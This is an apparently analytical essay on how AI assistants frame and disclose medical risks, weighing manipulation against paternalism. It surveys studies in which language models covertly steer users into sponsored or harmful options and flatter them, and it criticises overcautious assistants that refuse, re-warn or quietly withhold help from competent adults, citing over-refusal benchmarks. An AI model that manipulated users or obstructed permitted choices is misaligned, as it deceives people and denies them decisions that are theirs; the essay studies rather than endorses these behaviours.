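An assistant has to frame a risk in some way, but it still needs an acceptable reason for the frame it chooses. It can choose a frame because more people understand it, but not because more people buy the operation when they hear it. Some defenders of nudges conclude that because framing is unavoidable, choosing a frame deliberately isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the counterexample of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway car but isn't therefore entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door.

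One way to be fair is to give both frames, the 5 in 1,000 people who are harmed and the 995 who are not, which adds only a few words. Giving both doesn't help with loaded language or the choice of stories, and the order of the frames may still have some effect.

An assistant can also avoid misleading people by using the same format for benefits and harms. Suppose surgery relieves pain in 80 of 100 people and physiotherapy in 50. A clinic could truthfully advertise that surgery "raises the chance of relief by 60%" and "adds only 0.5 percentage points of risk", but the first figure is relative and the second is absolute. A reader who compared them directly would think the benefit was 120 times as large as the risk. It is actually 60 times as large, because surgery relieves 300 more people for every 5 it injures. If a violinist considers an injury 100 times as bad as relief is good, the advertisement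 would lead her to choose surgery, although physiotherapy suits her better. Each figure is correct, so a fact-checker who looked at them separately would miss the problem.

The assistant could also ask whether it would be willing to explain its choice of wording to the user. It could comfortably say "I've used counts per 1,000 so that you can compare the benefit with the risk", but hardly "I said 99.5% because people who read that are more likely to book". Sunstein thinks this kind of openness is usually necessary but not enough, since a cinema that announced its subliminal advertisements would still be wrong to show them. Knowing about an influence also doesn't reliably cancel it. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) told people that the default answers on a form about end-of-life care might influence them, and the defaults still had much of their effect.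 The assistant's explanation therefore has to be one that users would accept, whether or not the wording still influences them.

A company can also measure whether choices change with the wording. Suppose 1,000 people see the figure for patients who escape injury, another 1,000 see the figure for patients who are injured, and 700 of the first group choose surgery compared with 550 of the second. The wording then changes the choice of at least 15% of people. This test can't show which wording is better, so the company should also ask both groups to state the risk and the benefit in their own words. If one group understands them better, its choices are probably the better guide.

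The people most easily swayed are likely to be those for whom the options are nearly equal. Someone who considers the damage 55 times as bad as relief is good loses only 0.025, on the scale used earlier, if the wording leads them to choose physiotherapy over surgery. Someone who considers it 200 times as bad loses 0.7 if the wording leads them to choose surgery. An average shift of 15% could therefore be almost harmless or quite serious, depending on whose choices changed.

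For most answers, it should be enough to give both frames, use one format and name the injury plainly. The other two tests matter more when a developer wants to emphasise something, and the last one needs far more users than one conversation provides.

### Whether frightening people can respect their autonomy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into protecting themselves. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with about 27,000 participants, to compare people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards what the message recommended. With an effect of that size, a random person from the frightened group would be closer to the recommendation than a random person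 from the comparison group about 58% of the time.

Fear appeals had a larger effect when the message assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work (0.43) than when it did not (0.21). In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages did not seem to work better than moderately frightening ones, though the estimate was imprecise. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition under which fear appeals backfired.

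Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) are less confident. Their review, *Threatening communication*, included only studies that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond to it, and that measured behaviour. Six studies qualified, and in those the threat had an effect only when people were well able to respond. Six is a small number, but much of the larger analysis concerns attitudes and intentions rather than behaviour. Both reviews support telling people what they can do about a danger.

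These results measure how far people moved towards the message's recommendation, which is a sensible test of success when nearly everyone should follow it. Few people would object to a frightening label that got them to wear gloves when using drain opener. But an irreducible risk leaves no precaution to recommend, so a fear appeal about nerve damage amounts to an argument for physiotherapy. It would push the violinist towards the option that suits her, but it would harm people whose pain makes every day miserable by pushing them away from theirs, and a more effective appeal would harm more of them.

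Fear can still be part of a good decision. On Noggle's account, emotions help by drawing attention to what matters, and a person who felt nothing on hearing about a permanent injury might not have taken it in. In *Is it unethical to use fear in public health campaigns*, Chapman (2018) defends frightening campaigns partly because people who don't live with a disease may not appreciate how bad it is. An assistant can fairly give a frightening description of what numb fingers make difficult if it also states the probability, describes untreated pain as vividly, and doesn't keep returning to the subject after the user has understood.

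Consent also matters. Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who asks his wife to help him stop drinking by any technique she can think of, including manipulation. Similarly, if a smoker asks an assistant to scare them off cigarettes, the assistant helps them carry out their own plan by giving a gruesome answer. A user who asks how two treatments compare has not asked the assistant to influence them this way.

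### Reassurance and sales

Debates about fear appeals concern pushing people away from danger, but an assistant can also manipulate people towards it. Suppose a patient is considering a procedure that can cause nerve damage at random, however fit the patient is. Telling them "You've clearly done your research, and someone as fit as you will sail through" gives the false impression that their fitness protects them. On Noggle's account, this is manipulation through hope instead of fear.

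Language models tend to flatter users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers about personal conflicts made people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. Participants also rated those answers higher and trusted the model more. The experiments didn't concern medical risks, but they suggest that flattery persists because companies that train assistants on users' ratings may reward misleading reassurance.

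Companies can steer customers by using fear and comfort together. Sunstein describes American banks that urged customers to "STAY PROTECTED" by signing up for overdraft cover. The wording made customers afraid of losing something, and the product then exposed them to high fees. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, Sunstein also counts hiding crucial information as manipulation. The cosmetic surgery company that forbids its assistant to discuss complications would be doing this if the assistant still described the benefits.

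Sunstein is more tolerant of ordinary advertising because everyone knows that its purpose is to sell. People use an assistant more like an adviser, and may not realise that a sentence is part of a sale. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 people to choose a book with the help of either a search engine or a language model. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when the search engine placed it prominently, and 61.2% when a model promoted it. Most of them did not detect the steering, and a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference. People would presumably take more care over an operation than a book, but they would also find it harder to judge the recommendation for themselves.

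### How far models can shift people

The largest experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. They estimated that a model set up for maximum persuasion would shift opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51% and instructions on how to argue by up to 27%, while tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The training and instructions worked largely by getting the model to make more factual claims, and the more persuasive versions were also less accurate.

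*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) found a larger role for tailoring. Its 900 participants debated either a person or GPT-4. When the model had basic facts such as the opponent's age and education, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64.4% of the comparisons where one side did better. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. The larger study is probably the better guide to the average effect, but neither study gave the model anything like the months of private conversation an assistant with memory may have access to.

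Studies of choices are more relevant to risk disclosure than studies of political opinions, which people can change in an experiment without losing anything. Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-Making Is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people financial and emotional dilemmas to discuss with an assistant. Some assistants had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option. The table shows the percentage of people who moved towards harmful options.

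| Assistant | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and a list of psychological techniques | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The list of manipulation techniques made no noticeable difference, so a developer could not make such an assistant safe just by forbidding well-known ones. The dilemmas were hypothetical, and the sample was small.

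Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, on public policy, finance and health. When researchers told the model to manipulate people, it did, and it changed some people's beliefs and behaviour. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. Counting suspicious phrases in an assistant's answers is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how those answers affect readers.

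The same persuasive abilities can also help people. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which a model raised people's accuracy on a quiz by about 12 percentage points when it argued for the right answers, and lowered it by about 15 when it argued for wrong ones. People evidently couldn't reliably tell good advice from bad. Companies have since replaced the models used in these experiments with more capable ones, so the figures may understate what current assistants could do if someone set them up to persuade.

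### What users notice

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot answers in 11 situations. One answer in each pair contained a "dark pattern", a design that misleads or pressures users. The researchers defined these patterns by their effect, regardless of intent.

Participants readily noticed false claims of authority, signs of a commercial agenda, prying questions and an overconfident tone. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgment, as a frightened patient might. A few people recognised a manipulative answer but preferred it anyway because it was comforting or convenient.

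The study was small, and participants saw the neutral answer beside the manipulative one, which must have made the difference easier to spot. A user who receives only "someone as fit as you will sail through" has nothing to compare it with. Shi and colleagues also cite research on websites in which subtle dark patterns more than doubled sign-ups to a dubious service, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash. Companies that want to steer people therefore have an incentive to do it subtly, and users can't be the main safeguard.

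### The European prohibition

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The first prohibition covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second prohibition covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that materially distort their behaviour and meet the same harm requirement.

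An assistant that lied about an operation's dangers to win customers could well meet the first set of conditions. Saying "99.5% are unharmed" probably would not. The sentence is true, anyone can work out that 0.5% are harmed, and it would be hard to prove that a particular patient would have refused surgery if told "5 in 1,000". The Act covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, so a company can't excuse a distortion just by saying it didn't intend it. But it is arguable whether the word "purposefully" covers techniques that a model picked up in training. The Act's preamble adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

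The requirement of harm is also difficult to apply when slanted wording harms some people and helps others. Suppose a company's wording reaches 100,000 people and tips 5,000 of them from physiotherapy into surgery. About 25 more people would have permanent nerve damage, and about 1,500 more would have relief from their pain. A regulator might struggle to call that significant harm overall, although the company steered 5,000 people into an operation for its own profit.

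Older consumer law may reach further. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which covers businesses that deal with consumers, can treat a correct statement as misleading if the overall presentation deceives the average consumer and affects what they buy. It doesn't require significant harm. A clinic whose assistant advertised "60% more relief" beside "0.5 points of risk" would face more legal risk under that directive than under Article 5. But the directive would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant that slanted its answer and wasn't selling anything.

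## Where paternalism begins

An assistant can describe a risk fairly and still take the decision away from the user. Suppose the violinist has read that surgery leaves 5 in 1,000 patients with permanent nerve damage. She thinks it over and asks the assistant to email the clinic to book the operation, and the assistant refuses for her own good. Philosophers call this paternalism, because it treats an adult roughly as a father treats a young child.

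### Dworkin's conditions

Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard definition. An act or omission is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will do them good.

The assistant's refusal clearly meets the consent and motive conditions. Whether it interferes with the violinist's liberty is less clear, because she can write to the clinic herself in two minutes. A refusal interferes more with a user who has few alternatives, such as someone who can't type and relies on an agent for all their correspondence.

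Seana Shiffrin proposed a broader account in 2000, in which paternalism means substituting your judgment for someone else's on a matter that is properly theirs to decide. In her example, someone refuses to help a friend build shelves because they think the friend should be more self-reliant. The refusal is paternalistic even though the friend can still build the shelves. This account suits assistants better because they can seldom stop people from acting but can easily treat an adult as unfit to decide.

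An omission fits Dworkin's definition more closely. If the assistant leaves surgery out of a list of treatments because it expects the violinist to regret having it, she loses an option without knowing it, so she can't consent to the omission unless she has waived disclosure beforehand. Leaving out a trivial risk isn't paternalistic, since the aim is to keep the answer short and the user loses nothing she needs for the decision.

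Nagging is the weakest case because a fourth warning about nerve damage removes no options and hides no facts. But it takes up the violinist's time, and does so without her consent once she has asked the assistant to stop. An agent that asked "Are you sure?" before every step of the booking might wear her down until she gave up, which would have the same effect as a refusal.

### Soft and hard paternalism

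In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. An onlooker may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if a fall is possible rather than certain, Mill says only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others may warn him but not stop him. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

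The qualification covers the violinist's operation, which is dangerous but very unlikely to injure her. An assistant also nearly always has time to warn the user, since the user reads the answer before acting. So the bridge example does little to justify an assistant doing more than warning a competent adult.

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) distinguishes soft from hard paternalism. Under soft paternalism, others may interfere with a dangerous choice only while they find out whether it is voluntary, or if it is substantially involuntary, for example because the person is misinformed, drunk or under pressure. Hard paternalism overrides choices that are voluntary and informed. Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism, and he doubted that it was really paternalism.

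When a user lacks only information, soft paternalism justifies only disclosure. If the violinist thinks the operation is harmless, telling her about the risk of nerve damage makes her choice more voluntary, and the assistant has no further reason to interfere.

Feinberg also thought that a choice should be more fully voluntary when the possible harm is graver or harder to reverse. This is sensible, but an adviser could abuse it by setting an impossible standard for any choice they dislike. If the assistant asked the violinist for one more week of reflection every time she confirmed her decision, it would be practising hard paternalism presented as soft paternalism.

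### Controlling information for someone's good

Alvin Goldman introduced the term "epistemic paternalism" in 1991 for controlling what people learn so that they form truer beliefs. Judges do this when they keep a defendant's past crimes from jurors who might give those crimes too much weight. Writers now also use the term more broadly for controlling information for a person's good, which would include therapeutic privilege.

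Excluding evidence from a jury is easier to justify than withholding the risk of nerve damage from the violinist, even though people often overreact to rare, vivid harms and she might decide more accurately without hearing about it. She is deciding about her own hand, while jurors decide somebody else's fate. Published rules govern what jurors hear, and lawyers for both sides can argue over it, but nobody would argue for the violinist's right to the missing figure. The assistant can also counter an overreaction by adding that 995 in 1,000 patients avoid the injury.

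### Refusals that protect the company

The three goals in OpenAI's October Model Spec (2025) included preventing serious harm to users and others, and keeping the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. A refusal that serves only the company is not paternalistic, because it isn't meant to benefit the user. It needs a different defence, such as a business's freedom to choose which services it offers.

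Often a refusal could protect either the user or the company. The same document asked the assistant to give information on medical, legal and financial questions, but not definitive advice that a licensed professional would give better. When a user in one example asks whether to buy shares in a particular company, the approved reply declines to give direct advice, mentions that most people do better with index funds, and offers to set out the case for and against the shares. This protects an inexperienced investor from a bad purchase and OpenAI from a complaint.

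One way to tell whether a refusal is meant to protect the user or the company is to ask whether the company would still refuse if nobody could sue or criticise it. Users can't find that out, so the assistant should give the real reason when it refuses. If a violinist asks about an operation and hears "I can't recommend a treatment in this service", she knows to ask someone else. If she hears "I don't feel comfortable helping with this operation", she may wrongly conclude that the operation is unusually dangerous, when the assistant refused because of a rule about liability.

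### A scale of responses

The table shows seven ways an assistant could respond when the violinist, who is competent and already knows the risk, asks for help booking the operation.

| Response | What the assistant does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Writes the email | Acceptable |
| Answer with the risk | Writes it and mentions the 5 in 1,000 | Acceptable, though she already knows |
| Ask about goals | Asks what she needs her hand for | Acceptable if she gets the email whatever she replies |
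| Advise against | Explains why physiotherapy may suit her better, and writes the email | Acceptable once |
| Repeat the warning | Raises the risk again after she has said she understands it | Mildly paternalistic |
| Hold back detail | Writes a vague email in the hope that nothing comes of it | Paternalistic and deceptive |
| Refuse | Declines to write it | Paternalistic but open |

For such a user, paternalism begins when the assistant repeats its warning. Advising against the operation once gives her reasons she can accept or reject, and she gets the email either way. A repeated warning contains no new reason, so it can change her mind only by tiring or frightening her. The assistant could reasonably mention the risk again if something relevant changed, for example if she later said that the surgeon would operate on her left hand, which she had assumed was safe.

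Asking about a user's goals can also be paternalistic. "What do you need to be able to do afterwards?" helps the assistant give better information, but "Why do you want this?" becomes a demand for justification if the assistant won't help until it gets a satisfactory answer.

Some people would reasonably object to the assistant giving advice at all, because many users defer to it. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied people who treat language models as authorities on subjective personal questions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner. In 68,000 prompts from public datasets, this use became more common between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. The researchers also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, many of whom hadn't realised they were using AI this way and were unhappy to find out.

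In an example from OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, a user who is no longer sure about their boyfriend asks whether to break up with him. OpenAI rejects the reply "Honestly? Yes" because it answers the question for the user. In the approved reply, the assistant says that only the user can decide and asks when things began to change.

Saying only that the choice is the user's is a good answer when the question is about a boyfriend the assistant has never met, but it would be a poor one for a violinist asking whether to have the operation. A well-informed friend would give her more help. The assistant could tell her that surgery is the better choice unless she thinks nerve damage would be at least 60 times as bad as relief would be good, and that her remarks about her career suggest she might think so. She can then check the reasoning and disagree with it.

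Holding back detail without saying so is worse than refusing, although it seems more helpful. If the assistant gives the violinist a deliberately vague email, she may wait weeks for a reply and blame the clinic, whereas after a refusal she would know to write the email herself. OpenAI's preferred alternative to a flat refusal, a "safe completion", avoids this deception because the assistant briefly explains why it can't answer fully and then helps as far as it can. But an assistant that limits its help only for a competent adult's own good is still being paternalistic, even if it is open about the limit.

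### What moves the line

Doubts about a user's competence can justify a firmer response, because the choice may not be voluntary. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. The approved reply doesn't search for flights, and instead suggests rest and talking to a professional or someone the user trusts. The trip itself would be safe for most people. The signs of mania justify the delay, which should end once those signs have passed.

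A strange or risky choice is not enough evidence that a person is unable to decide. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 forbids drawing that conclusion merely because a decision is unwise. An assistant that did so could declare anyone who disagreed with it incompetent. It should look for signs independent of the choice, such as confusion about what a proposed operation is or a plan that reverses from one message to the next.

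Assistants should also be more protective of children. Mill excluded children from his harm principle, and OpenAI adds safeguards for users under 18 to the rules that apply to everyone. A 14-year-old who asks how to fast for five days should get a much more protective answer than an adult. But an assistant usually has to guess a user's age. If a company treated every user of uncertain age as a child, it would protect some teenagers but impose a child's rules on many adults.

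In an acute crisis, the assistant may have to respond to a danger that the user hasn't mentioned. OpenAI gives the example of someone who has lost their job, can't pay the rent, and asks where to buy a rope. The approved reply expresses concern and suggests a crisis line without naming a shop. Someone who only wanted to tie down a roof rack loses almost nothing, because everybody knows that hardware shops sell rope. The reply helps mainly by offering support, since withholding the name of a shop would hardly prevent a suicide. Neither users nor developers can override OpenAI's rule against encouraging self-harm.

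Declining to help someone isn't paternalistic when the aim is to protect other people. The violinist may accept a risk to her own hand, but if she plans to drive home while still drowsy from the anaesthetic, she can't accept the risk on other drivers' behalf. An assistant can decline to help her plan the drive even if she is fully competent. It shouldn't apply this reasoning to every effect on others, though. For example, her orchestra would miss her if she were injured, but that doesn't give the orchestra a say in her treatment.

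When a choice can't be undone, an assistant has more reason to check it with the user, but the decision is still the user's. Surgeons perform operations that risk permanent nerve damage if the patient consents. Before paying a non-refundable deposit, an assistant can reasonably confirm that the user has the right date and knows the main risk. Once the user has confirmed, the assistant has no further reason to stop them just because the choice is permanent.

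### OpenAI's examples of risky choices

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec applies these distinctions to household dangers. In one example, the assistant is watching a live video of someone cooking when the person steps away from a lit stove. OpenAI wants the assistant to stay silent at this point and calls "Don't leave a pan unattended" a premature warning. Once dark smoke comes from the pan, the assistant should speak up.

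A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a pan left for a moment causes a fire 1 time in 10,000, and a fire is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary interruption. On average, staying silent then does a tenth as much harm as interrupting. If smoke raises the chance of fire to 1 in 10, silence does 100 times as much harm. OpenAI's rule has a weakness, because the cook may be too far away to hear by the time there is smoke. If an assistant can tell that the cook has left the house, it should speak up before it sees smoke.

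The premature warning would be annoying but hardly paternalistic, because the cook remains free to ignore it. The more interesting examples are requests for help. When a person on a video call holds up a chainsaw and asks how to use it, OpenAI approves a reply that assumes the person is a beginner and recommends professional guidance. Another person, whose grip on the knife looks loose, asks whether they are chopping vegetables correctly. OpenAI rejects almost the same sentence about professional guidance as unhelpful, and approves a reply that points out the loose-looking grip and suggests a video on handling knives.

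OpenAI explains the difference by the level of risk and the skill needed to reduce it. A slip with a kitchen knife usually means a cut finger, but one mistake with a chainsaw can kill a beginner. That justifies recommending a lesson, but the approved reply gives no safety information, not even about protective clothing or kickback, in which the saw suddenly jumps towards the user. Someone already holding a chainsaw may well start it anyway. Much of this danger is avoidable, so a better reply would recommend training and also explain the worst hazards, which would respect the beginner's freedom to decide and help protect them from injury.

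The fentanyl example has a similar gap. A user asks whether it is bad to take this very strong opioid twice a week. OpenAI rejects a reply that begins by refusing "in good conscience" to endorse it, and approves one that warns of overdose and contamination and suggests seeking support. The approved reply has a much better tone, but it doesn't mention naloxone, a medicine that can reverse an overdose, or the danger of using alone. A person who isn't ready to stop needs that information most, and leaving it out to avoid seeming to approve would make them less safe.

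OpenAI also told the assistant, under the heading "Highlight possible misalignments", to note briefly when a request seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals. Once the user understands the concern, the assistant should respect their decision and never become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative". This guidance places the start of paternalism at roughly the same point as the scale above.

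OpenAI's own example doesn't quite follow the rule. A user who is fed up with their job asks for a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. In the approved reply, the assistant recalls that the user is saving for a home, says it wants to "pause before drafting", and offers other paths to consider. The reminder is useful, but the user must ask again to get the letter. The assistant could have written the letter and put the reminder above it. It had little reason to wait, since having a draft doesn't commit the user to sending it.

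### Moralising

An assistant can also be overbearing without trying to protect the user. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that is asked for a tobacco company's business plan and insists on discussing the ethics first. This reply is moralising, because it addresses whether the business is right, not whether it is good for the user. OpenAI rejects it because a company whose models followed only the instructions they judged good for society would be deciding moral questions for an enormous number of people.

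The same worry applies to judgments about users' own good. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) argues that an AI system assists people only if it helps them advance the plans and projects that matter to them. A system meant to help can fail to do this and become paternalistic. For example, an assistant that steered the violinist towards the treatment with the best average outcome might ignore the activity she has built her life around.

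### The October 2026 revision

According to Newsroom America, human agency is one of the five values in OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec and means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The new version also has a default on supporting it.

The revision, as quoted by Mowshowitz, warns about two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally, or seeks only immediate approval, fails people in situations they did not foresee. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own, "risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI's middle course is to raise overlooked consequences, which Mowshowitz sums up as warning people that they are being idiots and letting them be idiots.

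The passage's example of someone who might later regret sending an angry email is an easy case. Most people who regret an angry email wish they had waited, and waiting until morning usually does no harm. The violinist's case is harder because she could regret either choice. She might lose the feeling in her fingers after surgery, or spend years in pain after physiotherapy and wish she had taken the 1 in 200 risk. It isn't obvious what she would want on reflection, so an assistant should describe both possible regrets and not assume that the cautious choice is wiser.

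Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers. That matters here because people can agree about an angry email and still disagree completely about how hard an assistant should try to dissuade a competent adult who wants to climb alone in winter or stop a medicine because of its side effects. OpenAI could show where it draws the line with an example in which the user hears the warning, rejects it for a reason most people would find weak, and asks for help anyway.

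### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to consider their long-term flourishing. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Anthropic also counts needless caveats and unrequested lectures as failures, and says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

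This is a clearer answer to the hard cases than anything in the OpenAI passages above, because it establishes which consideration should usually take priority. Claude still has to identify the exceptions that the word "generally" allows. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character. Rules make it easier to predict whether an assistant will help with the winter climb, but an assistant that uses judgment can notice that a particular climber sounds desperate.

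Anthropic's approach to wellbeing also relies on reflection. It accepts that people may depend on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. Claude therefore has to guess what a person would endorse, which is close to guessing what people "really" want, something OpenAI worries about. The guess is fairly harmless if it leads Claude to offer an explanation with the code, but much less so if it leads Claude to withhold the code.

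### Over-refusal and its opposite

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving models harmless requests that look dangerous. For *XSTest*, Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 of them, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python program. Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model, refused 38% outright. *OR-Bench*, a much larger test from 2024, found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Over-refusal has since declined, at least on tests of this kind. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused well under 1% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

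Over-warning also seems to have fallen, judging by the near disappearance of medical disclaimers described earlier. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its newer models follow the Model Spec better than older ones, based on a small set of scenarios chosen to cover as many of its rules as possible. Part of the improvement comes from judging older models by more recent rules.

These figures are weak evidence about paternalism, because a refusal to explain how to kill a Python process comes from misreading the question, not from protecting people from their own choices. A better test than any of these would involve adults who understand a real risk and want to take it, and would count separately how often a model refuses, repeats a warning or leaves something out without saying so.

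There is also evidence of the opposite problem, where assistants take over people's judgment by being too agreeable or too directive. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations showed severe potential for such distortion, but the rate was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and seemed to be increasing. Users tended to rate conversations with potential for distortion more highly than others. A company that used these ratings to decide which refusals and warnings to remove could therefore leave users more satisfied but with less control over their decisions.

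### One policy for very many people

The best argument for extra caution is that a company has to choose one policy for everyone who sends its assistant a message like the violinist's, including people who are confused, very young or in despair. A surgeon who gets to know the violinist can safely trust her to decide. A mistake that harms 1 user in 10,000 would harm 10,000 people if 100 million used the assistant.

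But the same policy also restricts everyone else. Suppose that everyone who asks about the operation would otherwise have surgery, and that a refusal would send them all to physiotherapy. This second assumption exaggerates an assistant's power. If 5% of them rate the harm of nerve damage at 100 and the rest rate it at 10, the refusal makes each person in the first group better off by 0.2 and each person in the second worse off by 0.25, on the scale used earlier. For every 1,000 people, the total gain is 10 and the total loss is about 238. The loss is about 24 times the gain, and the ratio is the same for a million people.

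The number of users therefore doesn't favour either side. The decision depends on what share of them need protection, how much they would gain from it, and how much it would burden the others. A sentence about nerve damage could give the 5% the same gain of 10 per 1,000 people, if they act on it, with a reading burden of only 1. The gentle reply about the rope is worthwhile even if very few of the people who send that message are suicidal, because it burdens the others so little.

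The calculation also puts every part of a person's life on a single scale of value. London and Heidari object to this because some interests may not be open to trade-offs. Someone who was refused help with her own treatment could fairly complain even if she turned out to be 0.2 better off with physiotherapy.

Scale does make mistakes harder to escape. Doctors err in different directions, so a patient who meets an overcautious one can ask another, but someone who asks the same assistant again will probably get much the same answer. This is a reason to test a policy carefully before adopting it, whether it leans permissive or restrictive.

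A company can reduce the loss by letting users change the policy. OpenAI placed as many of its October 2025 instructions as possible at the level that users can override most easily, partly "to avoid being paternalistic". A climber who is tired of warnings can switch most of them off. The company can't offer the same switch for its response to a suicidal crisis, because the people who most need that protection might be the first to turn it off.

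## What a good risk disclosure would contain

The eight conditions below are a proposed standard for how an assistant should disclose the material risks of a decision to the adult making it. They combine the law and evidence described so far, but no court, regulator or company has adopted them, and nobody has tested them as a set.

1. Name each material risk once, and say plainly what the harm is.
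2. Where good figures exist, give absolute numbers with the same denominator for benefits and harms.
3. Describe the main alternatives in the same way, including doing nothing.
4. Say where the figures come from and how far off they could be.
5. Say which part of the risk the user can reduce, and how, and which part nobody can.
6. Offer more detail, and give it to anyone who asks.
7. Respect a user's wish not to hear about a risk.
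8. Once the user has chosen, help fully with that choice.

A user's wish not to know overrides the duty to name a risk, although the assistant may check that wish once if the harm is serious and permanent. The assistant may also mention a risk a second time if something relevant changes.

### Evidence from decision aids

Patient decision aids come closest to this standard among the tools researchers have tested. They set out the options and help people work out what matters most to them.

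The review mentioned earlier from the medical evidence network Cochrane, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), combined 209 randomised trials covering 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. It compared decision aids with usual care, which was sometimes general information and sometimes nothing. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on tests of knowledge and were 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. If 30 of 100 people would have an accurate idea without an aid, about 58 would with one.

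Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* found that people who used a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that fitted their values. This result is less certain because few of the studies measured it. People's regret about their decisions did not differ.

These results support most of the first six conditions, but the trials tested whole aids, so they don't show which parts helped. Cochrane also describes the aids as a supplement to talking with a clinician. Researchers prepare an aid carefully for one decision, whereas an assistant writes its answer on the spot and may get the figures wrong.

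### When a language model seeks consent

*Consent-GPT*, a 2023 proposal, describes a language model that would explain an operation to a patient and answer questions. The model would refer unresolved concerns to the clinician and keep a transcript.

*Is Consent-GPT valid?* (Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) tested what the public thinks of this idea. In the study, 376 British adults read about Robin, a patient who needs gallbladder surgery. Everyone read the same conversation about the operation, written by GPT-4, but some read that Robin had the conversation with the surgeon, some with a junior doctor, and others with an AI app. The table shows how many agreed, strongly or somewhat, that Robin's consent was valid and that they would have been satisfied with the process.

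| Who explained the operation | Consent was valid | Satisfied with the process |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 97.6% | 96.8% |
| Junior doctor | 96.2% | 93.1% |
| AI app | 87.6% | 59.5% |

Neither the wording of the disclosure nor a lack of time can explain the drop in satisfaction. The wording was identical, and Robin could use the app for two weeks but had only ten minutes with either doctor. One participant thought a doctor in the room might have read Robin's body language and prompted more questions. Participants also trusted doctors more than specialised medical AI to give accurate advice (8.4 compared with 4.1 out of 10).

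Participants then imagined that Robin had a known complication even though the surgeon had operated carefully, which makes it an irreducible risk. They rated from 0 to 100 how justified Robin would be in suing the hospital. When the app had explained the operation, the median rating was 20 if it had mentioned the complication and 81 if it hadn't. When the surgeon had explained it, the medians were 10 and 75. People evidently cared much more about whether Robin had been told of the risk than about whether the app or the surgeon had explained the operation.

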